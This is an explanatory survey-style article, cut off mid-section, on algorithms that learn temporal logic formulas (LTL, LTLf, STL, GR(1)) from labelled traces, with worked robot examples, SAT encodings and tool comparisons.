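# Learning Temporal Logic Specifications from Demonstrations and Sample Paths, and Whether People Can Understand the Results

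## Traces, temporal logic and what it means to learn a formula

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must happen during a process, what must never happen, and in what order. Engineers use its formulas to specify programs, hardware and robots. People normally write these formulas by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Over the past two decades, researchers have therefore built algorithms that take records of behaviour, sometimes labelled good or bad, and search for a formula that describes the good ones. In principle, a person can then read the formula and judge whether it specifies the right behaviour.

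A delivery robot should pick up a parcel and then deliver it. We can describe each step of its run with two atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are either true or false: p, "the robot picks up the parcel at this step", and d, "the robot delivers the parcel at this step". For each step, we record the set of propositions that are true, and any proposition not in the set is false. A trace is a finite sequence of these sets. For example, the trace {p}{}{d} describes a pickup, a step in which neither thing happens, and a delivery. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use almost the same robot to explain who needs algorithms that learn formulas. Their imagined user knows what the robot should do but cannot write it in temporal logic.

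### Formulas on finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if-then" (→). Its version for finite traces goes by the name LTLf. Number the steps of a trace from 0 to n − 1. A formula is true or false at each step, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at step 0. The rules for a step i are these:

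- An atomic proposition p is true at i if p belongs to the set at step i.
- X φ ("next") is true at i if the trace has a step i + 1 and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at some step j, with i ≤ j < n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at i if φ is true at i or at some later step. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ ("always") is true at i if φ is true at i and at every later step. It abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

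We can now write the robot's task as F(p ∧ F d), which means that a pickup happens at some point and a delivery happens at that point or later. We evaluate the formula on {p}{}{d} from the innermost part outwards.

| Formula | Step 0: {p} | Step 1: {} | Step 2: {d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | false | false | true |
| F d | true | true | true |
| p | true | false | false |
| p ∧ F d | true | false | false |
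| F(p ∧ F d) | true | false | false |

The bottom row is true at step 0, so the trace satisfies the formula. In the trace {d}{}{p}, where the delivery comes first, F d is true only at step 0 and p only at step 2. They are never true at the same step, so the trace does not satisfy the formula.

The single-step trace {p,d}, in which pickup and delivery happen at once, also satisfies F(p ∧ F d), because "eventually" includes now. This convention goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which brought temporal logic into computer science and includes an axiom that makes the present part of the future. A designer who wants the delivery to come strictly later has to add an X. *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification* (Roy, 2024) does this with F(o ∧ F X c), for a cleaning robot that must empty the bins of an office (o) before it visits the rubbish container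 (c). Roy and Huang's user wants something stricter still, G(p → X(¬p U d)), which requires a later delivery after every pickup and forbids a second pickup in between. That formula rejects {p}{p}{d} but accepts a robot that stands still all day, because it requires a delivery only after a pickup.

### Infinite runs and continuous signals

Pnueli had in mind programs such as operating systems, for which halting is abnormal, so standard LTL is defined over infinite traces. The rules are the same except that there is no last step, which greatly changes the meaning of some formulas. On an infinite trace, G F d means that deliveries never stop, but on a finite trace it means only that the last step contains a delivery. At the last step of a finite trace, X d and X ¬d are both false, so G X φ is false on every finite trace for any φ. Some authors therefore add a "weak next" operator, which is true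 at the last step by default. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, the usual reference for LTLf, that the logic is less expressive than it first appears. A learning algorithm that takes infinite traces as input needs a finite way to store them. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) assume that each trace ends in a loop, and they store the part before the loop and the loop itself as two finite words.

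Many machines produce signals, which are records of real-valued quantities, such as speed or distance, over time. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL) to describe them. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, for example "distance < 0.5", and its temporal operators carry time intervals. F[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at some time between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b] φ is true if φ holds throughout that interval. φ U[a,b] ψ is true if ψ is true at some time in the interval and φ holds from t until then. A typical requirement from circuit design, given in a later article by Maler and Ničković, is that the absolute value of a signal x always stays below 6 and that, whenever a trigger rises, the absolute value drops below 1 within 600 time units and stays there for at least 300. The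 second half can be written G(rise → F[0,600] G[0,300] small), where "small" means that the absolute value of x is below 1. A learner of STL therefore has to find numbers as well as a formula. STL also provides a graded verdict, called robustness, which measures the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates a formula.

### Consistency and size

The basic learning problem starts from a set P of positive examples, which the formula should accept, and a set N of negative examples, which it should reject. A formula is consistent with the examples if every trace in P satisfies it and no trace in N does. Suppose that someone has watched the delivery robot and sorted five traces:

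- positive: {p}{}{d} and {}{p}{d};
- negative: {p}{}{} (the parcel never arrives), {d}{p}{} (the order is wrong) and {}{}{d} (a delivery without a pickup).

F(p ∧ F d) is consistent with all five. So are infinitely many other formulas, and one of them requires no insight at all. Neider and Gavran describe how to build it. For each pair of a positive and a negative trace, find the first step at which the two differ and describe the difference with a string of X operators. Join the descriptions with "and" for each positive trace, then join the results with "or". For the robot this gives, after the removal of a repeated term,

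(p ∧ X X d) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬d ∧ X p).

The formula classifies all five examples correctly, but it also accepts {}{p}{}, in which the robot keeps the parcel, and rejects {}{}{p}{d}, a correct delivery that starts one step later. It overfits because it encodes only where the examples happen to differ and nothing about the task. The construction still proves that a consistent formula exists whenever no trace appears in both sets, so a search through larger and larger formulas must end.

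To exclude such answers, most papers look for a minimal formula, meaning a consistent one of the smallest possible size. Researchers count size in two main ways. Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas, so a repeated part counts once. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) gives the example (p U G q) ∨ X(G q), which has size six: the whole formula, its two halves, G q, p and q. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, count the nodes of the syntax tree, the diagram that shows how operators and propositions nest. This gives the same formula size eight, because G q and the q inside it each appear twice. In the worst case, the tree is exponentially larger than the list of distinct subformulas. Roy and Huang also count tree nodes but treat a negated proposition such as ¬q as a single node, so G(p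 → F ¬q) has size five rather than six. Two papers that both report success "up to size 10" may therefore have solved somewhat different problems.

F(p ∧ F d) has size five on either count. No smaller formula in the operators above separates the five robot traces, so the right formula is one of the smallest here. If the observer had left out the trace {}{}{d}, however, X X d would have sufficed, with size three, and it requires a delivery at the third step but no pickup. Even with all five traces, (F p) U (X d) is also consistent and has size five, yet it accepts {d}{d}, two deliveries without any pickup. Neider and Gavran point out that a sample can have several minimal formulas with different meanings, and their algorithm does not rank them. More examples, or better chosen ones, are the obvious remedy. The problem is worse without any negative examples, because the formula "true" accepts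 every trace and no formula is smaller.

There are two arguments for preferring small formulas. The first, common in machine learning, is that simpler models tend to generalise better to new cases, as Camacho and McIlraith (2019) argue in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*. The second is that small formulas are easier for humans to comprehend, which Neider and Gavran write that they "believe" and use to justify the computation the search requires. That search can be slow because the learning problem is NP-complete even for restricted fragments of LTLf, as Bathie and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

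### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and software can do much of it automatically. Validation checks whether the specification matches what people want, so somebody has to compare the formula with an unwritten intention. Given the specification X X d, a verifier would approve a robot that performs the delivery action at every third step but never fetches a parcel. Validation is more pressing for learned formulas because no person wrote them knowing what each part was for. Roy and Huang assume that non-experts cannot judge whether a learned formula captures their intentions, so their method asks the user to label individual traces instead.

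### From written formulas to learned ones

Pnueli assumed that people would write the specifications. He proposed temporal logic as a way to prove properties of programs, mainly invariance (something holds throughout the run) and eventuality (one situation guarantees that another will follow). His only temporal operators were F and G. An operating system that answers every request satisfies G(request → F grant), and formulas of this shape are still the standard examples.

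Attempts to generate properties of code automatically also date from the 1970s, but the name "specification mining" comes from a 2002 paper, *Mining Specifications*, by Ammons, Bodík and Larus. They argued that programmers' reluctance to write formal specifications held verification back. Their tool took traces of programs calling a software interface, such as the functions that open, use and close a network connection, and inferred the rules of correct use. The traces had no labels, so the researchers assumed that common behaviour is mostly correct, and the tool discarded rare patterns as likely bugs. Its output was a state machine, a diagram of states with arrows for the permitted calls, which a programmer was supposed to validate by inspection before a verifier used it.

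Texada, a tool from 2015, produces LTL formulas from a template with gaps, which the user supplies. It reports every way of filling the gaps that holds in the logs. In *General LTL Specification Mining*, Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh (2015) show this with a handful of login records and the template G(x → X F y), "y always follows x at some later step". Texada returns G(guest login → X F authorized). The template can be any LTL formula, which earlier miners did not allow, but someone has to think of it first. In an accompanying paper, *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, Lemieux and Beschastnikh used the tool to study a stack, a data structure where programs add items ("push") and remove them ("pop"). They found, among other things, that pops did not always come after pushes. They also conceded that both of their demonstrations worked because they knew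 in advance which properties to look for, and that correct and incorrect properties may be hard to tell apart in general.

Neider and Gavran removed the need for templates in 2018. Their algorithm uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that make a Boolean formula true, to find a minimal formula of any shape that fits the examples. Camacho and McIlraith published a related method for finite traces in 2019, aimed at two problems in artificial intelligence, recognising an agent's plan and telling agents apart by how they carry out a task. The field has grown quickly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* began with more than 3,000 papers from 2000 to 2024, though only some of them remained after screening.

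### Why a formula?

Inverse reinforcement learning is another way for a machine to learn a task from demonstrations. It infers a reward function, which usually assigns a number to each state of the world and so has trouble capturing the order of events. A delivery robot gets the same reward for reaching the customer's door whether or not it picked up the parcel first, unless the designer has built that history into the state. A temporal logic formula expresses the order directly. It also expresses a requirement, whereas with a reward function, a gain in one thing can make up for the loss of another.

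A neural network could learn to sort traces into good and bad. Camacho and McIlraith compared their formulas with deep-learning classifiers on behaviour data and report that the formulas were about as accurate and took far less time to learn. Verification and planning software can also take a formula as input without translation.

State machines offer that advantage too, so the case for formulas over state machines rests more on brevity. Roy gives the example "whenever p is true, q is true exactly n steps later". The formula grows in proportion to n, while the smallest equivalent deterministic state machine needs on the order of 2ⁿ states, because it must track which of the last n steps had p true. But Roy also lists a rather tangled formula whose state machine has just two states.

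The most common argument for formulas is that people can read them. Camacho and McIlraith call this a premise of their paper and offer modest support for it, noting that non-experts use LTL in software development and that formulas sound natural when English words replace the operators, as in "Always have-key". Roy calls interpretability "a highly subjective issue", knows of no established measure for comparing formulas with state machines, and leaves studies with human subjects to others.

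An example in the same thesis suggests why such studies matter. A robot fetches coffee through doors d₁ and d₂, and Roy explains its failures with F((¬d₁ ∨ ¬d₂) → G X ¬coffee), which the thesis translates to mean that if the agent eventually finds one of the doors closed, it never collects coffee later. But an "if-then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the formula accepts any run with at least one step at which d₁ and d₂ are both true, whether or not the robot collects coffee. Replacing the outer F with G would make the formula match the English, at least on infinite runs. If a specialist can mistake the formula's meaning for the English one, other readers probably will too, and experiments with people are needed to find out how often.

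## Setting up the task: the data, the vocabulary and the form of the formula

Before a learning algorithm can be used, someone has to decide which runs to record, which facts to note at each step and what kinds of formula to allow. These choices limit what the algorithm can find. Poor choices are easy to miss because the algorithm will often still return a formula that fits every example.

### The data

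The 110 papers reviewed in *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* start from source code, recorded runs or earlier specifications. With recorded runs, what can be learned depends a good deal on whether negative examples are available. In *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the positive trace, the robot visits A and then stays in B. In the negative trace, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. The developer wants a formula that forbids getting stuck in R, but a learner may return A ∧ X G B, "start in A and then stay in B". Even the formula A is enough to separate the two traces, because only the positive one starts there. A negative trace that also started in A would rule out the formula A, which is why negative examples are most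 useful when they are close to acceptable behavior.

Negative examples can be hard to get. Neider and Roy note that for self-driving cars and medical devices, producing bad runs may be infeasible or may harm people. Simulation avoids the danger. Zhang and colleagues generated traces from a model of a voting machine and labelled them by hand. Users who have only positive examples need another way to stop the learner from returning "true". Zhang and colleagues' tool, ATLAS, lets users forbid implications with the same formula on both sides, such as p → p, but this restriction doesn't exclude p ∨ ¬p, which is also always true.

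Traces should also be complete. If a log stops between a request and its grant, G(request → F grant) is false on it, even if the system was working properly. A learner that takes the log as a positive example will discard the correct rule. Some algorithms treat each trace as ending in a loop, so someone has to decide which part of the log repeats. If the last step of {p}{}{d} repeats, the delivery robot never stops delivering and G F d is true, but if an empty step follows and repeats instead, the robot delivers once and G F d is false.

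Finally, the runs should cover varied situations. Lemieux and Beschastnikh warn that mining from a single run is brittle, and illustrate this with a log of four traces from a program that uses a queue. In one trace, the program creates the queue, adds an item, checks whether the queue is empty and removes an item. From this trace alone, the template "x always precedes y" would yield six rules, one for each pair of events. Two of these rules hold only by accident, and the other three traces contradict them. They are that the program adds an item before it checks for emptiness, and that it checks before it removes an item. Given all four traces, Texada reported only the remaining rules, including that the program adds an item before it removes one.

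### The vocabulary

In robotics, a labelling function determines which atomic propositions are true in each state of the world. Whoever writes this function fixes the vocabulary of every formula an algorithm can learn. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must stay out of the conference room while the room is busy. An algorithm can learn this rule only if someone has chosen to record whether the room is busy, as well as the robot's position.

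Texada's users write search patterns that pick events out of a program's text log. By default, the tool stops with an error at a line that matches no pattern. Users can tell it to skip such lines, but then the learned formulas cannot include events from those lines.

The way a log groups facts into steps also affects which rules appear to hold. Lemieux and Beschastnikh tested Texada on the dining philosophers problem, in which five philosophers sit round a table and neighbours share a chopstick, so neighbours must never eat at the same time. They changed the program's logging so that every entry gave the state of all five. Texada then found that philosopher 2 never eats at the same time as philosopher 1 or 3, and it did not report this for philosophers who aren't neighbours. If each entry had named only the philosopher whose state had just changed, no entry would have shown two of them eating,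 and the rule would have appeared to hold for every pair.

Zhang and colleagues' voting machine example is inspired by a real election fraud in Kentucky. A voter enters a password, selects a candidate, presses "vote" and confirms. In the fraud, the voter leaves before confirming, and a corrupt official enters the booth, presses "back", selects another candidate and confirms. ATLAS learned G(selectCandidate → voterInBooth), which allows a selection only while the voter is in the booth. It could not have learned this formula if the researchers had left out the propositions about who is in the booth.

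Suppose the log recorded only the buttons. An honest vote would be "password, select, vote, confirm", and the fraud would be "password, select, vote, back, select, vote, confirm". The true rule concerns who presses the buttons, so no formula about buttons can express it. A learner would still find a formula that separates the two traces, and one of the smallest is G ¬back. But pressing "back" only happens to occur with the fraud in this sample. The formula would reject an honest vote if the voter went back to change their selection, and it would accept a fraud in which the voter leaves earlier and the official doesn't need to go back.

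The gap becomes visible when an honest voter presses "back", because the same trace then appears as both a positive and a negative example, and no formula is consistent with both. Methods that tolerate faulty traces would treat this as a labelling error, so it helps to check first whether a proposition is missing. Recording everything doesn't fully solve the problem, since each extra proposition enlarges the search and may correlate with the labels by chance.

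### Free search and templates

Searching the whole logic requires no prior idea of the rule, but the smallest consistent formula may have little to do with that rule. Zhang and colleagues show this with a program in which two processes share a resource. Each process repeatedly waits for its turn and then enters a "critical section", the part of the code that only one process may run at a time. The symbols start₀, wait₀ and cs₀ mean that process 0 is at its first line, is waiting, and is in its critical section, respectively. Given a correct run, Neider and Gavran's tool Flie may return start₀. More correct runs would not help, because every run begins at that line. The remedy is to restrict the form of the formula.

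Texada's templates, called property types, are the most restrictive option. Each blank takes a single event, so there are finitely many candidates and the tool can test them all. In a log with 980 kinds of event, a template with two blanks can be filled in almost a million ways. Texada took 59 seconds to check a small set of templates against twenty traces of 10,000 events each, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can handle much larger traces than ATLAS. Texada also has an option to leave out rules such as "x is always followed by y" when they hold only because x never happens.

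A user who does not know which template to try can start from the 67 that come with Texada. Many of them derive from *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, in which Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett aimed to spare engineers from writing complicated formulas. For example, it takes five nested "untils" in LTL to say that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call and the opening of the doors. Their system splits a requirement into a pattern and a scope. The main patterns are absence (p never happens), existence (p happens), universality (p always holds), precedence (q only after p) and response (p always leads to q). Other patterns cover counts and chains of events. The scope is the part of the run where the pattern must hold. It can be the whole run, the part before or after some event, the stretch between two events, or the stretch from one event until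 another that may never occur.

In 1999 Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 511 of them, or 92%, matched one of these patterns. Response, universality and absence accounted for 80%, and 80% of the specifications applied to the whole run. This supports trying a few simple templates first. But the researchers did the matching themselves, and they or their collaborators and students had written 304 of the specifications. The pattern system also seems to have changed what this group wrote, so the frequencies partly reflect habit. After its introduction, all of the group's specifications matched a pattern, and the share with a limited scope rose from 5% to 33%. The collection came from hardware, software and control systems, so it is weaker evidence about the tasks that people demonstrate to robots. Some methods for learning from successful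 demonstrations still rely on these patterns and use Bayesian inference to choose among combinations of them.

### Sketches

Lutz, Neider and Roy (2022), in *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic*, leave more of the formula open. A sketch can omit a subformula of any size, a one-argument operator such as F, or a two-argument operator such as U. Engineers who know that a rule concerns what follows a request p can write G(p → ?) and have the missing part learned from examples.

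The paper's introductory example shows how easily a sketch and its examples can conflict. The sketch is G(p → ?), and Lutz and colleagues suggest X F q for the blank. In the positive example, p and q alternate forever. In the negative example, which is meant to forbid responses without requests, q is true at every step and p never is. This makes G(p → ?) true in the negative example whatever replaces the question mark, so no filling can exclude it. A negative example in which p is always true and q never is would suit the sketch. Forbidding responses without requests requires a precedence rule instead.

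Unlike a free search, a sketch may have no solution even when no trace is labeled both positive and negative, and this can be a helpful warning. Lutz and colleagues prove that this can happen with the sketch G(?), the positive trace {p}{q}{q}… and the negative trace {q}{q}…. The positive trace is identical to the negative one from its second step on, so whatever holds at every step of the positive trace also holds at every step of the negative one.

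Software can test for such conflicts before it searches for a filling. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how large the missing part must be. Lutz and colleagues get round this by having a SAT solver look for the truth value of the blank at each step of each trace. The values have to meet three conditions:

- They agree with the meaning of the operators around the blank.
- They make the whole sketch true on the positive traces and false on the negative ones.
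- They are the same at any two steps from which the traces continue identically, because LTL formulas look only at the present and the future.

If such values exist, so does a filling, because joining descriptions of the differences between traces can always separate the "true" steps from the "false" ones. Deciding whether a sketch has a solution is therefore in the complexity class NP.

LTLSketcher, Lutz and colleagues' tool, can also complete a poor sketch with a formula the analyst didn't want. For the two processes, an analyst who wants a rule about what must never happen might enter G(?), and the tool may return G F start₀, "process 0 keeps coming back to its first line". This formula matches the sketch, but it requires something to keep happening instead of forbidding something.

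### Constraints on the learned formula

ATLAS gives the user finer control by accepting, besides the traces, constraints on the formula's syntax tree, written in first-order logic, and prioritised objectives to maximise or minimise. For the two processes, the analyst can ask for a formula G φ where φ contains no temporal operators and mentions the critical sections as often as possible. ATLAS then finds G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which says that the processes are never in their critical sections together. The template G(? → F ?), applied to a bad run in which both processes wait for ever, may yield G(wait₀ → F start₀), which is an odd rule because start₀, the first line of the program, comes before the wait. If the analyst requires the second blank to come later in the program than the first, ATLAS returns G(wait₀ → F cs₀), which says that whenever process 0 is waiting, it eventually enters its critical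 section.

Objectives can also be used to repair an existing formula. For example, a robot arm has the specification F green ∧ G ¬red, "reach the green region and avoid the red one", and its designer now wants the arm to visit a blue region as well. ATLAS keeps as much of the old formula as the new traces permit and adds F blue.

Zhang and colleagues first compared ATLAS with Flie on 485 problems without constraints. ATLAS was at least as fast on 86% of them, including those on which both timed out, and took 67 seconds on average, compared with 97 for Flie. They then built 138 problems with constraints from their case studies and gave each tool three minutes per problem. ATLAS found an expected formula for 113, Flie for 35 and LTLSketcher for 13. On the 30 problems about the two processes, ATLAS found one for all 30, Flie for 2 and LTLSketcher for none.

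These results show that constraints help a tool find a formula the researchers already had in mind. They are weaker evidence that an analyst could discover an unknown rule this way, because an analyst who asks for a formula about critical sections must already suspect that critical sections matter. Zhang and colleagues concede that their choice of use cases may favour ATLAS. They built it mainly for experts and expect non-experts to struggle with the constraints.

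### The GR(1) form

Sometimes the intended use of a formula settles its form. In reactive synthesis, software constructs a controller that satisfies a formula whatever its environment does. For LTL in general, the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Generalized Reactivity of Rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment for which it grows only polynomially with the number of states. A GR(1) formula has the form

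(I ∧ G S ∧ G F J₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₘ) → (I′ ∧ G S′ ∧ G F K₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Kₖ).

The left side of the formula contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains guarantees by the system. Each side has one condition that holds at the start, one that holds at every step, and some that hold again and again. For the delivery robot, G F open → G F d means that if customers keep opening their doors, the robot keeps delivering. The user has to specify which propositions the environment controls and which the system controls.

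*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1MINE, a tool that keeps this skeleton fixed and searches only for the parts without temporal operators. It starts with single propositions, then tries longer combinations and different numbers of conditions. The researchers tested it on 60 specifications in GR(1) form and 60 from a synthesis competition that were not in that form. For each specification, they generated 20 positive and 20 negative traces of six steps and gave the tool three minutes.

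| Tool | Solved, GR(1) set | Solved, other set | Formulas no controller can satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1MINE | 60 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 0 of 98 |
| ATLAS, free search | 33 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 12 of 51 |
| ATLAS with a GR(1) constraint | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 23 |

Without the division between environment and system, the free search can return formulas that require behaviour the system doesn't control. For a buffer that serves several senders, ATLAS returned a formula requiring that sender 16 eventually make a request. This formula separates the traces, but no controller can force a sender to make a request. All twelve unusable formulas had this defect, and the free search's other results were trivial, such as "x eventually happens". The constrained version did poorly, but Kouteili and colleagues gave ATLAS a narrower form, with one assumption, one guarantee and no conditions on the start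 or on every step.

GR1MINE found no formula for 22 specifications, the ones whose original formulas contained patterns outside GR(1), so failure was a sign that the form was wrong. Success is harder to interpret, because "solved" means only that the tool found a formula that separates 40 short traces, and many formulas besides the original could do that. A GR(1) formula also accepts every run that breaks its assumptions, whatever the system does in it.

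The following table matches common situations to families of method.

| What is available | Family of method |
|---|---|
| Good and bad traces, but no idea of the rule's form | Free search for a minimal formula (Flie) |
| Long logs without labels, and a guess at the kind of rule | Templates whose blanks take single events (Texada) |
| Good and bad traces, and part of the formula | Sketches (LTLSketcher) |
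| Good and bad traces, and wishes about the formula's structure or an old formula to repair | Constraints and objectives (ATLAS) |
| Good and bad traces, and a plan to synthesise a controller | GR(1) learning (GR1MINE) |
| Successful runs only | Search for the most specific formula, or Bayesian inference over templates |
| Traces with some wrong labels | Methods that minimise the number of misclassified traces |
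| Real-valued signals | Methods for STL |

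## Finding the smallest formula that separates good traces from bad ones

When someone has good and bad traces but doesn't know the rule's form, the usual approach is to look for the smallest formula that separates the two. Some algorithms use a SAT solver for this search. Others generate formulas in order of size and test each one on the traces. The delivery robot example is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows how much the resulting formula depends on which traces are in the sample.

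### A worked example

Suppose the observer has four traces so far:

- positive: {p}{}{d} and {p}{d}{};
- negative: {d}{p}{} and {}{d}{p}.

The learner may use ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U, and a formula's size is the number of distinct subformulas it contains. The smallest consistent formula is p, "the robot picks up the parcel at the first step". Both good runs start with a pickup and neither bad run does, so p separates them without mentioning deliveries.

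Then the robot makes a good run, {}{p}{d}, in which it waits one step before it starts. The formula p rejects this trace. A smallest formula that classifies all five traces correctly is ¬d U p, "no delivery until there is a pickup". It has size four, counting the whole formula, ¬d, d and p.

No smaller formula separates the good traces from the bad ones. A formula that mentions only p cannot separate {}{p}{d}, which is good, from {d}{p}{}, which is bad, because the pickup comes at the same step in both. A formula that mentions only d likewise cannot separate {p}{d}{}, which is good, from {}{d}{p}, which is bad. The formula therefore needs both propositions, and size three leaves room for only one connective. The candidates are p ∧ d, p ∨ d, p → d, d → p, p U d and d U p, and each misclassifies at least one trace. The closest is d → p, which wrongly accepts {}{d}{p} because there is no delivery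 at the first step.

The new formula is closer to the task, but it accepts {p}{}{}, in which the robot picks up the parcel and never delivers it. If the observer adds that trace as a negative example, no formula of size four fits any longer. At size five, F(p ∧ F d) fits, and so does G(p → F d), "every pickup leads to a delivery", which also accepts a robot that does nothing.

Adding traces can only remove candidates, so it never makes the smallest formula smaller, but adding operators can. Many tools include Release, written R. The formula φ R ψ is true if ψ holds up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or up to the end of the trace if φ never holds. With Release, p R F d fits all six traces at size four. It requires a delivery to be happening or still to come at every step up to and including the first pickup. Without Release, the direct way to write this is ¬(¬p U ¬F d), which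 has size seven.

The formula p R F d accepts {}{}{d}, a trace with a delivery but no pickup. Here, the list of allowed operators determines whether the smallest formula can require a pickup. Labelling {}{}{d} as negative would eliminate both p R F d and G(p → F d), but not F(p ∧ F d). An observer who doesn't yet know the rule is unlikely to think of adding this trace, so Roy and Huang have software look for traces on which rival formulas disagree.

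### The search as a SAT problem

Neider and Gavran's algorithm tries sizes n = 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn. For each size, it builds a Boolean formula Φₙ that a SAT solver can satisfy exactly when a consistent temporal formula of size n exists.

The method treats the unknown formula as a graph with one node for each distinct subformula. The nodes have numbers from 1 to n, the whole formula is node n, and the parts of a subformula always have lower numbers than the subformula itself. For ¬d U p, node 1 can be d, node 2 can be p, node 3 is "not" applied to node 1, and node 4 is "until" with node 3 on its left and node 2 on its right. The solver has to find all this by setting three groups of true-or-false variables:

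- x(i, λ) means that node i carries the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) mean that node j is the left or right part of node i.
- y(i, t), with a separate set for each trace, means that the subformula at node i is true at step t of that trace.

Some constraints make sure the x, l and r variables describe a well-formed formula. They require every node to have exactly one label, and every node after the first to have exactly one left part and one right part. The algorithm ignores any part that the node's operator doesn't need. Node 1 has to be a proposition.

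Other constraints apply the rules of temporal logic to the y variables. If node 3 is a "not" applied to node 1, then y(3, t) is the opposite of y(1, t) at every step. If node 4 is an "until" with nodes 3 and 2 as its parts, then on a trace of three steps

y(4, 0) ↔ y(2, 0) ∨ (y(3, 0) ∧ y(2, 1)) ∨ (y(3, 0) ∧ y(3, 1) ∧ y(2, 2)).

In words, p is true now, or p is true at the next step and ¬d is true now, or p is true at the last step and ¬d is true at both steps before it. The algorithm writes such a condition for every label and every choice of parts, because the solver picks the label and parts only later. Finally, it requires y(n, 0) to be true for each positive trace and false for each negative one.

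For the five robot traces and size four, this comes to 112 variables: 40 for labels, 12 for parts and 60 for truth values. The table shows the truth values for ¬d U p. Each group of digits gives the values at the three steps of a trace, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Node | {p}{}{d} good | {p}{d}{} good | {}{p}{d} good | {d}{p}{} bad | {}{d}{p} bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: d | 001 | 010 | 001 | 100 | 010 |
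| 2: p | 100 | 100 | 010 | 010 | 001 |
| 3: ¬d | 110 | 101 | 110 | 011 | 101 |
| 4: ¬d U p | 100 | 100 | 110 | 010 | 001 |

The verdict depends only on the first digit of each entry in the bottom row, and that digit is 1 for the good traces and 0 for the bad ones. The table follows the rules for finite traces. In Neider and Gavran's setting, where traces end in a loop, "next" at the last stored step refers to the start of the loop.

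The first solution is minimal because any consistent formula of size n gives a solution of Φₙ. The formula's labels, parts and truth values on the traces supply values for all the variables. So if the solver finds that Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ have no solution, no consistent formula of size one, two or three exists. Conversely, any solution of Φ₄ gives a consistent formula.

The proof shows only that the formula is as small as possible. If several minimal formulas exist, the user can ask for more than one. On the final robot sample (without Release), repeated requests would eventually return both F(p ∧ F d) and G(p → F d). Neider and Gavran present this as a way to get several explanations of the same data, but someone still has to choose among them.

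### How far the SAT method reaches

The length of Φₙ grows with the cube of the formula size and the cube of the length of each trace. To test the algorithm's limits, Neider and Gavran made 192 samples from common specification patterns. For each pattern, they generated random traces of ten steps, sorted them by whether they satisfied the pattern, and added one proposition unrelated to the pattern. The algorithm handled samples of considerable size, but it frequently ran out of time once a sample had more than about 2,000 steps in total (around 200 traces).

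Their second algorithm gives up minimality to scale better. It runs the SAT method on small random subsets, for example three positive and three negative traces at a time, until the resulting formulas can together tell every positive trace from every negative one. A standard method then arranges these formulas in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that classifies a trace. With subsets of three, this algorithm finished all 192 samples in 21 seconds on average. The results were 1.41 times as large as the minimal formulas on average, though about 70% were the same size. The pattern behind the sample was often one of the formulas in the tree. That is encouraging, but the patterns were small, and the traces were random and so more varied than demonstrations usually are.

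They also tried the SAT method on a real protocol. Apache Zookeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, has its servers elect a leader by exchanging messages. An earlier testing tool had found a schedule of messages after which servers commit to different leaders. Neider and Gavran generated 20 orderings of the events in that schedule and 20 orderings of a normal one, with twelve propositions about who had received a message from whom and who had committed. The algorithm returned

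¬recv(2,1) U comm(1),

which means that server 1 received nothing from server 2 before it committed to a leader. This has the same shape as ¬d U p, and it correctly identifies the difference between the two schedules. All 40 traces came from just two schedules, however, so the formula explains one failure and may not cover others. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment took a lot of manual work. They even had to leave some information out of the propositions to keep the algorithm from returning an obvious answer, such as that two servers had committed to different leaders.

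Camacho and McIlraith arrived at a similar method in 2019 by having the solver look for an alternating automaton, a type of state machine that can follow several branches at once and accept a trace only if all of them succeed. The automata they used have the same expressive power as temporal logic and almost the same structure as its formulas. Neider and Roy conclude that the encoding is "almost identical" to the 2018 one. Their survey also describes several later refinements. One lists the possible shapes of the graph first, so that several solvers can work on different shapes at the same time. Another handles wrong labels by using a MaxSAT solver, which can leave some constraints unsatisfied. The GR(1) learner of Kouteili and colleagues also builds on the 2018 encoding.

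### Why no method is fast on every sample

Bordais, Neider and Roy prove in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas* that the problem is hard even when nothing changes during a run. In a slightly simplified version of their examples, a machine has four warning lights, w₁ to w₄. One faulty run shows w₁, w₂ and w₃, another shows w₂ and w₄, and a third shows w₁ and w₄. A normal run shows no lights. We want a smallest formula that accepts the faulty runs and rejects the normal one.

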